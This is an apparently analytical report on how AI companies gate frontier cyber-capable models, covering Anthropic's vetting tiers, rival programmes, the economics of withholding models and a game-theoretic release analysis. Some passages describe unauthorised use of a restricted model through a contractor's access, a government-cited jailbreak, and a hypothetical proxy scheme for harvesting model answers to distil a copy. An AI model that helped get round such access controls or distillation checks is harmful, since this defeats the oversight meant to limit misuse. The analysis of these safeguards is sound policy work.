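Suppose Claude's safeguards keep interrupting a hospital security team analysing malware. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, an administrator applies once for the whole hospital. The administrator gives the hospital's legal name, address and registration number, shows a passport or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. The hospital must also describe its security work and attest that its staff log in with more than a password and replace their API keys every seven days.

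The hospital would probably want Defense Access, the lowest of three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The other two are mainly for red teams, which attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
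| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Red teams face stricter requirements. They must attest that they run background checks on staff and work only on devices the organisation controls, and supply evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

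An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, also from October, gives reasons for turning applicants down. Anthropic considers the laws an applicant operates under and whether someone could divert the model's abilities or force the applicant to share its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

The 30-day record-keeping described earlier is the default, though some customers are already exempt, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. For others that cannot let Anthropic hold their data, the company is preparing a system that runs automated checks on records in the customer's own cloud storage.

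An approved customer may use the model on its own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm needs separate approval for each service it sells to clients. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and the client gets only the finished work, such as a list of flaws. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let a firm's customers prompt the model freely. This restriction limits misuse and stops a rival trying to copy the model from collecting its answers through an approved company's product.

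Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so Anthropic presumably still checks these customers for distillation. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organisation using the API exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days.

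### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

These rules grew out of a much smaller scheme. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. The company offered it through *Project Glasswing* to 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

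Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and committed up to $100 million in free credits. At those prices, the credits would buy at most 800 billion output tokens, or 40 times the size of the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3. Even this small group of partners could therefore generate far more text than a copier needs, and Anthropic depended on them to keep it secure.

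On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The new users included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

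A week later Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to partners that already had Mythos Preview, and released Fable 5, the version with safeguards, to everyone (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also began using Mythos 5 in Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and recommends fixes, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*. Customers of that product get the model's findings but can't prompt it freely.

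The three tiers opened in October with Mythos 5.1. An independent security researcher with a paid account and a passport can now apply for Mythos and expect an answer within about two days. Members of Project Glasswing move to the top tier without a new review. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68 percent less than Mythos Preview did.

### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

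OpenAI started vetting security workers two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described a pilot that verified users' identities and then interrupted their security work less often. The rules still banned stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission.

In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It offered the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can check a program for malware without its source code. The ordinary GPT-5.4 stayed on general sale, so OpenAI was restricting permissions and extra skills, whereas Anthropic had restricted a whole model. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI objects to any company trying to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and favours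 automated checks with objective criteria. Even so, it at first limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

In June OpenAI restricted access to whole models, releasing GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models only to a small group of partners at the US government's request. It gave the government the partners' names. The Stack cited a Bloomberg report that there were 20 of them. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

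President Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month telling agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for early government access, according to Fortune (2026). Companies in the scheme could let the government use a powerful new model for up to 30 days before a wider release. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration approved GPT-5.6 for general release after 13 days and that OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

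Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September with a smaller specialist model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. The program had more than 650 partners, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google runs background checks on applicants. Approved organisations may give access only to their own security teams, must track how employees use the model, and may not share or resell it.

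Google first released Gemini 4 Carbon, its strongest model at the time, through the same programme. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Google announced on 28 October that Carbon would go first to some of the cyber defenders and that the company was taking part in the government's voluntary testing. Carbon went on general sale on 10 November, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

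| Model | Restricted release | First users | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations | Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, after 63 days |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | Ordinary GPT-5.4 already on sale |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | About 20 partners | After 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | Some cyber defenders | After 13 days |

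### The dispute over motive

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos because criminals could use it to attack software, and because neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had good enough safeguards. In *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026), The Economist pointed out three other benefits to the companies. Rivals without access to a model cannot copy it, the company can save scarce computing power, and it gains bargaining power over firms that build products on its models.

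OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). But exclusivity attracted customers. The Economist reported that the board of an Asian bank summoned its chief executive within days to explain how the bank could get access too.

A company could have several of these motives at once, but each would lead it to act differently. A 13-day restriction would do little to prevent copying, because rivals can start collecting answers within a day of general release and the followers are at least six months behind. Copying does not explain the brief restrictions on GPT-5.6 and Carbon. It better explains the restriction on Mythos Preview, but Anthropic began selling Fable after only nine weeks, at nearly full strength for ordinary programming. A company trying mainly to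 stop copying would have waited longer. But Fable went on sale with a distillation classifier, so Anthropic may have been waiting for that as well as for the cyber safeguards.

The list of launch partners is also evidence that preventing copying was not the main motive. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA all train their own AI models, and Anthropic gave them access to Mythos on the first day. Anthropic may still have wanted to keep the model from the Chinese labs that were copying its other models, while trusting large American companies to honor a contract.

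Anthropic was short of computing power. It had recently limited how much customers could use Claude at busy times, and Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus 4.6, then its strongest public model. But a company that is short of chips can raise its price and sell to whoever pays, without checking what work customers do. It also has little reason to give away $100 million of usage. A shortage might help explain why the first group was small. But anyone can buy Fable, which is the same underlying model and presumably needs the same chips, so a shortage cannot explain why Anthropic still vets Mythos customers.

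The Economist's argument about bargaining power concerns applications such as Cursor, a coding tool that lets businesses switch between companies' models. If Cursor can't get the best model, some of its customers may move to the model maker's own tools. Anthropic has since allowed Mythos on some outside platforms, which weakens this explanation. But Anthropic still doesn't let other companies sell products whose customers can prompt Mythos freely, while its own Claude Security runs on the model. A company selling a competing code scanner could reasonably complain, although Anthropic would need much the same rule to prevent misuse.

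Fear of cyberattacks fits the overall pattern best, because Anthropic removes its restrictions subject by subject and keeps them where it thinks the model could do the most harm. Its internal records could test this explanation by showing whether it turned away suitable partners in April for lack of chips, and whether Fable's launch date depended on the cyber classifier or the distillation classifier. Another company's release of an equally capable model without safeguards could also test it, because keeping Mythos restricted would then do much less to prevent attacks, and Anthropic would need another reason to keep vetting its customers.

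### The unauthorised access in April

A handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord got around Anthropic's vetting and started using Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day the company announced it, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Quiroz-Gutierrez. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. Hackers had taken the information from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data.

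The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Its members had used Mythos regularly for two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story came out on 21 April. The main US cybersecurity agency, CISA, did not yet have the model, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems.

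David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He believed that China must already have gained access too. No public evidence supports that, but outsiders in this case were able to use the model for two weeks without Anthropic cutting them off. Anthropic was relying on the same kind of monitoring when it reported in September that it had seen no attempts to copy Mythos.

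Limiting the number of users at each organisation reduces the risk of a leak there, but the risk across the whole programme still rises quickly with the total number of users. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a leak in a given year, independently of everyone else. The chance of at least one leak among n people is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For the 25 people that one organisation may have in the top tier, it is about 2.5 percent. If all of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations filled their 25 places, the chance among those 5,000 people would exceed 99 percent.

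Copying a model takes a steady supply of its answers, whereas a single leak can be enough for a hacker. Wider access makes that supply easier to get. Suppose a proxy service used borrowed identities to get 100 individual accounts approved for Defense Access, and each sent 850 requests a day, Alibaba's peak rate per account. After 90 days the service would have about 7.7 million answers. At 2,000 tokens each, that is 15 billion tokens, three quarters of the Olmo 3 set, for about $600,000 in output charges. Identity checks make such a scheme harder, and heavy use by supposedly independent researchers might look suspicious. But Anthropic's clean record for Mythos dates from before individuals could apply this way, so it is weak evidence that the checks would work.

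### The order of 12 June

Customers who pass every check can still lose access if a government intervenes. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the country. It issued the order under its export-control powers and cited national security. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so keeping the models internal would not have avoided it.

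Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, so it shut down both models for everyone the same day, including American customers. Its other models stayed available.

The government was worried about a jailbreak. According to ypyl's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a summary on a personal website, Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

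On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, as GovCon Wire reported. The government lifted its controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to its models to get the controls lifted.

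Mythos 5 was still available only to selected US organisations at that point. Anthropic said it would work with the government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A company able to check nationality might have kept both models running for Americans in June. Such checks would also make it easier for a government to order similar bans in future.

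### Who is left out

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had approved about 200 organisations by then, or about one for every thousand in need if the total is only 200,000.

The October programme is much more open, but small firms still face obstacles. A security-testing firm without a recognised credential can get Red Team Access only if it has been in business for at least a year, has at least two certified testers, and can show a recent report or client reference. A firm less than a year old without such a credential could get only Defense Access, which does not cover penetration testing.

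Researchers outside security lost the most in the spring, when they could not use any Mythos-class model. An economist or a linguist can now buy Fable and will rarely run into its safeguards. Biologists can apply to a separate Anthropic programme for the life sciences. Google offers six months of free use of Carbon to scientists it selects from applicants, according to EconoTimes' *Google Broadens Gemini 4 Carbon Access With Researcher Program* (2026).

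Allied states are in a weaker position than their companies' purchases might suggest, because Washington can overrule the seller. Leicht noted in the spring that allied governments found only US corporations on the first list of Mythos partners. Leicht expects a new model to go first to US security agencies, then to trusted, mostly American defenders, and then to companies that pass strict checks. Everyone else would get it months later, mostly through finished products, and would have unrestricted access only once the next model was going through the same stages.

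Leicht also expects politics to distort the process. A spy agency that knows about secret software flaws may want to exploit them before an AI model helps others fix them, and a US administration could threaten to cut off a country's access during a trade dispute. Leicht warns that this could divide countries into "frontier haves and have-nots", with the second group poorer and less safe. The order of 12 June, issued after Leicht's essay, showed how quickly a government could cut off foreign users, though it also affected Americans.

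Leicht thinks AI companies cannot ignore the dangers of selling to everyone. The essay recommends building more data centres and making the world less vulnerable to misuse, so that companies have fewer reasons to restrict access. Allies could also offer cheap energy to American data centres in return for a contract that guarantees access to the best models. A company that broke the contract would lose the power supply to its expensive data centre.

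The main argument for staged access is that it gives defenders time. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Attackers cannot use the flaws that defenders fix before then. Many people without access also benefit, because so much software is shared. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, which protects everyone who installs the update.

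How long the benefit lasts depends partly on how many flaws there are. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the security expert Alex Stamos gave the optimistic view that the pool of flaws is huge but finite, and that defenders can find and fix them. If each new model finds many flaws that the last one missed, defenders will need another head start every time.

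The time available to fix flaws may also be too short. Anthropic says that flaws are now found faster than people can confirm, report and fix them. The roughly 50 original partners found an average of about 200 serious flaws each in under two months. A 13-day restriction, like those on GPT-5.6 and Carbon, gives a software maker time to repair its most urgent flaws but probably not to get the repairs installed everywhere. On 26 June, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

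Patches to shared software don't help an organisation that runs its own custom software. A small water company with custom control software has to find the flaws in it itself, and if it has no access to the best models, it may still be looking when attackers get those models.

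## What withholding costs the company

A developer also loses a sale each time it turns a customer away. The best evidence of what these sales are worth comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first offers shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and added third-quarter results on 2 November.

### Anthropic's revenue and costs

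Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that about 80 percent of the half-year revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. This is the closest public figure to the API's share of sales, though it may include businesses that pay by usage for Anthropic's own tools. Usage fees also made up most of the third quarter's revenue, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

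Running the models for customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half, or about 15 percent of revenue. Computing and infrastructure for research and future models cost four times as much, $9.7 billion.

The third quarter was bigger but less profitable. The figures below come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations.

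| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $2.0 billion in donation charges and $5.0 billion of computing power bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

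OpenAI's statements are much vaguer. After reports that the company had missed some internal targets for revenue and users, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a "vertical wall of demand", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The calculations below therefore use Anthropic's figures.

### Lost sales, customers and data

A company that withholds a new model still sells its older ones, so it loses only the extra income the new model would have brought in. Suppose that, after running costs, the new model would bring in $2 billion a month and the older ones bring in $1.5 billion from the same customers. Withholding then costs the company $500 million a month.

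Anthropic would need about $590 million in sales to earn a margin of $500 million at its average running cost. That is about a tenth of its monthly revenue in the third quarter, and a third of the increase in monthly revenue since the second quarter. A single new model could plausibly add that much in sales.

The loss grows if customers leave. In June PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic the top score among five leading AI companies for the quality of its revenue, and contrasted its business contracts with consumer services that rely on habit. But many of those contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to the S-1. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals they cannot cancel. By June it had about $10.8 billion in sales under contract but not yet delivered, Kahn reported. That is about two months of revenue at the third-quarter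 rate.

Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter gives some idea of how customers respond when a company's models fall behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Opus, some customers objected to the record-keeping that came with Fable, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that demand is always weaker in the summer, so the quarter's results cannot show how much each cause contributed.

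In the example, suppose a rival releases a better model after two months. The older model's margin falls to $1.2 billion a month, while the withheld model would still have earned $2 billion. Withholding then costs the company $500 million a month for the first two months and $800 million a month for the next four, a total of $4.2 billion. If no customers had left, the six-month cost would have been $3 billion.

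Some customers who leave will not come back when the model goes on sale, and in a fast-growing market the company also loses the growth in their spending. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means customers it had a year ago now spend about nine times as much. A customer who left in September 2025 while spending $10,000 a month might therefore have cost Anthropic $90,000 a month a year later. Anthropic does not expect its revenue to keep growing at similar rates, so customers who leave now should cost it less.

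Software companies that cannot buy the best model may also build their products on a rival's, which earns the rival a fee each time someone uses those products. Products such as Cursor can switch between models, so they could return quickly if the developer later sold its best model. A company that has spent months fitting its prompts and tests to one model has more reason to stay with it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants companies to be able to replace a general model without losing what their own systems have learned, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. If that becomes normal, a developer that withholds a model will both lose customers and win them back more quickly.

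The company also learns less from customers' use of its models. Stratechery argues that real-world use is the most powerful source of data for reinforcement learning, and thinks this is a major reason why Anthropic and OpenAI subsidise their subscriptions. The company can still learn from use of the older model what work people want done, but not where the new model fails. The loss is smaller if the company would not have trained on the new model's traffic anyway. Anthropic promised not to train on the records it keeps of Fable's use, although Stratechery suspects it eventually will.

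### The break-even calculation

The company can compare these losses with the lead it protects. Let M be the extra margin per month from selling the new model, T the number of months the company withholds it, and D the number of months of lead that a release would cost. Withholding pays if a month of lead is worth more than

M × T / D

With a margin of $500 million, six months of withholding and two months of lead, this comes to $500 million × 6 / 2 = $1.5 billion. The table shows the effect of changing each number on its own.

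| Number changed | Lower value | Break-even | Higher value | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra margin per month | $250 million | $0.75 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Months withheld | 3 | $0.75 billion | 12 | $3 billion |
| Months of lead lost by release | 1 | $3 billion | 4 | $0.75 billion |

A company can estimate the margin from its own sales, and it chooses how long to withhold the model. The effect on its lead is much harder to estimate, because researchers disagree about how much distillation helps copiers. Suppose the company sees a 50% chance that a release would shorten its lead by two months, and a 50% chance that it would have no effect because rivals would have caught up just as fast without the model's answers. The expected loss is then one month, so the break-even value doubles to $3 billion.

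Good safeguards on a public model have the same effect. If hidden reasoning and distillation classifiers cut the lead lost from two months to half a month, a month of lead must be worth more than $6 billion for withholding to pay.

The length of the delay also affects how much lead the company saves. If it releases the model after six months, rivals can start copying it then, and withholding may only have postponed the loss. The company saves the full two months of lead only if it has a better model to hold back by that time.

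A fuller version adds two terms:

((M − F) × T + C) / D

C is the cost of lasting losses, such as customers who never return. F is the monthly value of the computing power that withholding frees, minus its cost, because M already leaves out running costs. If the lost customers would have brought in $1.2 billion after the release and the freed chips are worth $200 million a month, the result is (300 × 6 + 1,200) / 2, again $1.5 billion. The two corrections cancel out here, but either could easily be several times larger.

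### What a month of lead is worth

A company with a better model than its rivals can profit by selling it or by using it to build the next model sooner. If the company withholds the model, it gives up those sales and can profit from its lead only through later products.

The amount the company spends to advance by a month is a rough guide to the value of a month of lead. Anthropic spent about $1.6 billion a month on computing for research in the first half of 2026, and presumably thought the progress was worth at least that. By this measure, a month of lead is worth slightly more than the $1.5 billion in the example, so a small change in any of the other numbers would reverse the answer.

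This measure may be too low, because it leaves out researchers' pay and Anthropic may expect its research to earn far more than it costs. It may also be too high, because much of that spending goes toward keeping up with OpenAI and Google, while the two months in the example are a lead over copiers already six to nine months behind. Those copiers threaten Anthropic's sales less than a close competitor with an equally good model does.

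### What scarce chips are worth

The $500 million margin holds only if the company can run the new model at Anthropic's average cost. But a company short of chips has to rent more at short notice. If the chips needed for the extra $590 million in monthly sales cost $90 million a month under multi-year contracts and three times that at short notice, the margin falls from $500 million to $320 million. A month of lead then needs to be worth only $960 million for withholding to be worthwhile. Nolan describes Anthropic's plan to replace these expensive chips with its own dedicated infrastructure, which would gradually weaken this argument for withholding.

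Leicht doubts that more efficient software will end the shortage for the newest models. Efficiency makes last year's abilities cheap, but the best model of the moment has become more expensive over time.

A company short of chips can choose to sell to fewer customers at a higher price. If its chips can produce 10 trillion output tokens a month, selling all of them at $25 per million brings in $250 million. Selling 4 trillion at $125 per million, the price of Mythos Preview, brings in $500 million and leaves 60 percent of capacity for research. This works only while enough customers will pay that much, and Anthropic has since made Mythos much cheaper. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* points out that a restricted release also lets the company admit new customers only as capacity becomes available.

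Some customers are also much less profitable than others. Stratechery cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a $200 subscription could buy $8,000 worth of Claude tokens at API prices. If producing those tokens costs 15 percent of the API price, a subscriber who used the full allowance would cost $1,200 to serve. A company could keep a new model out of its subscriptions and lose little, or even save money. That would free chips for other work, but it would not stop copying, because rivals could still buy the model through the API.

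### Using the model for research instead

Anthropic says in its S-1 filing that its models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz reads the filing as making "closing the loop", or using Anthropic's AI to build better AI, the core of the business plan. By his summary, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

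In November Anthropic went further, warning in a statement quoted by Rijo that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The warning is based on internal estimates and expectations for future models, so it is some evidence that the speed-up is large or soon will be. But it does not include a figure for how much faster Anthropic's research now goes.

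Even a large speed-up is not by itself a reason to withhold a model, because a company can use the model for research and sell it at the same time. Withholding adds only the computing power that customers would otherwise have used. (It also denies rivals the model's help with their own research, but that benefit is part of the lead.)

Anthropic's accounts suggest that withholding models would free up a modest amount of computing power. If the company had turned away every customer in the first half of 2026 and given their chips to its researchers, it would have had about 25 percent more computing power for research. Even if research had sped up by the same proportion, which is a generous assumption, Anthropic would have gained about a month and a half of progress in those six months. It would have given up about $14 billion in revenue after running costs, so each month of progress would have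 to be worth more than $9 billion to make up for the loss.

This calculation uses averages, and turning away customers who bring in little money per chip would cost less. The balance may also shift toward research as AI does more of the work. Human researchers can supervise only so many experiments, so at some point extra chips do them little good. A lab whose models design and run experiments could use many more chips, and might then earn more from an extra chip in research than from renting it to a customer.

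Anthropic warns investors that a model with the wrong goals could undermine the company's research, introduce weaknesses into its systems or corrupt the training of later models. A company that moves chips from serving customers to internal research by AI would be more exposed to these risks.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Investors who pay that much relative to the company's revenue are counting on rapid growth, and withholding its best model could make them doubt that the growth will come.

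The $3 billion direct cost in the example is 0.2 percent of that valuation. Investors' reactions could cost far more. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that the news of slower growth in the third quarter lowered Anthropic's expected value by about 4 percent, which would be $60 billion at the November valuation. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares and reduces the value of employees' stock, though it does not take money out of the company's accounts. Investors might instead see a withheld model as a sign that Anthropic is further ahead than they thought.

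Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and it owes much of that whether or not customers use its models. Kahn quotes its warning that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for these commitments. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could easily afford to withhold one model for six months. But it could not stop selling its best models for years without another source of income.

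Shareholders would have little power to force a release. Anthropic's founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic can therefore give up sales more easily than an ordinary listed company can.

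Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, summarises a filing in which Anthropic warns that rivals who distil its models could harm its business by making its products less distinctive and selling similar ones for less, without its safety controls. Anthropic also describes its model weights as valuable targets for state-sponsored spies.

Anthropic also warns that governments could delay or interrupt its sales. The June order that led it to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could recur, last longer or cover more models. The suspension is a poor test of what withholding costs. It was short and came only days after Fable went on sale, so the quarterly results cannot isolate its effect. Anthropic adds that tighter regulation in the West could let competitors elsewhere release products sooner.

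Limits that Anthropic sets for ethical reasons can also cost it sales. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and courts have since disagreed over whether that was lawful. Anthropic warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. But Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, and concludes from it that the company will not slow down alone.

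### When open sales cost more

Some people argue that selling a model openly costs a company more than withholding it. Stratechery describes a pessimistic scenario in which leading labs spend tens of billions of dollars on models that others distil soon after release and sell cheaply or give away. If the free alternatives become good enough, the labs never recover their costs. Leicht's argument, described earlier, is similar.

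Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and brings in $1 billion a month until copies appear, then $200 million a month after that. Suppose also that vetted customers would pay $600 million a month and that none of them leaks enough answers to make a copy. The table compares the model's first year under different plans.

| Plan | Income after running costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Open sales, copies after six months | $7.2 billion | $1.2 billion profit |
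| Open sales, copies after four months | $5.6 billion | $0.4 billion loss |
| Vetted customers only, no copies | $7.2 billion | $1.2 billion profit |
| Internal use only | None | $6 billion loss, before any gain from research |

If copies appear two months sooner, open sales lose money instead of making a profit, and the company does better by selling to vetted customers. Keeping the model internal is still by far the worst plan unless it produces more than $5 billion in research gains. The argument is therefore much stronger for selling to fewer customers, or selling only finished products, than for selling to nobody. Stratechery expects Anthropic to move that way by restricting its API and offering more products for particular kinds of work.

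The development cost also matters less once the model exists. The company has spent the $6 billion whether or not it sells the model, and even the plan that ends in a loss recovers most of the money. Fast copying is a better reason to put the money into data centres and products that rivals cannot copy through an API, or not to train such an expensive model at all, than to withhold a finished one.

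So far, copying has not stopped Anthropic's sales from growing. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while higher usage added about ten times as much. Nolan suggests that competitors' lower prices may explain the cuts and discounts, but those competitors did not necessarily copy Claude. In the first half of the year, revenue after running costs exceeded spending on research computing by about $4 billion, while Chinese labs were copying Claude on a large scale. Copies of the newest models may take longer to affect sales, so these results do not rule out the pessimistic case.

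## Why one company's restraint may not be enough

The value of withholding a model also depends on what other companies sell, because a copier needs only one good public model. If a lab keeps its best model internal while a competitor sells one nearly as good, the copier can train on that model's answers. Withholding then protects only the lab's small lead over the competitor.

Suppose a lab's new model is eight months ahead of the followers, and the best model on sale, which belongs to another lab, is seven and a half months ahead. Withholding the new model then protects at most half a month of lead. At the earlier figure of $500 million in lost margin each month, withholding for six months would lose the lab $3 billion, so a month of lead would have to be worth at least $6 billion for the lab to break even. The lab would probably also lose customers to its competitor.

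### Why each lab releases

Suppose labs A and B have equally good new models, and each must decide whether to release its model without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are each lab's profit, including the value of its lead over copiers.

| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
| A releases | A gets 7, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

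If both withhold, copiers get no new answers and neither lab loses customers to the other. If both release, they share the sales, but copiers catch up sooner. If only B releases, A's payoff is just 1, because A loses many customers to B and copiers can learn from B's model nearly everything they would have learned from A's.

If lab B withholds, lab A gets 7 by releasing and 5 by withholding. If B releases, A gets 4 by releasing and 1 by withholding. Releasing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Both labs therefore release and get 4 each, although each would get 5 if both withheld, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma.

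Real labs face this dilemma only if both would gain from withholding together, and Anthropic's accounts give reason to doubt that. If joint withholding gave each lab a payoff of 3, both would still release, and neither would have reason to regret it. The table also leaves out customers, who go without the better models when both labs withhold them.

The result changes if A is so far ahead that B's model is a poor substitute for A's. B's choice then hardly affects A's payoff. Whatever B does, A might get 5 by withholding and 4 by releasing, so A would withhold even if B released. Anthropic was probably close to this position with Mythos Preview in April, but OpenAI had a competitive model less than three months later.

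Labs also face this choice repeatedly, since each releases several models a year. Suppose each lab withholds as long as the other does, but once either releases, both release in every later round. The lab that releases first gains 2 immediately (7 instead of 5) and loses 1 in every later round (4 instead of 5). If δ is the chance that each round is followed by another, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). Withholding is at least as good as releasing when this number is at least 2, so δ must be at least 2/3.

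Labs could easily police an agreement to keep their strongest models internal, because nobody can hide a public release. But a lab that expects the next model to decide the race will care little about how the others respond afterward. The agreement also gets weaker as more labs join. If each of five labs has a 90 percent chance of keeping to it, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent.

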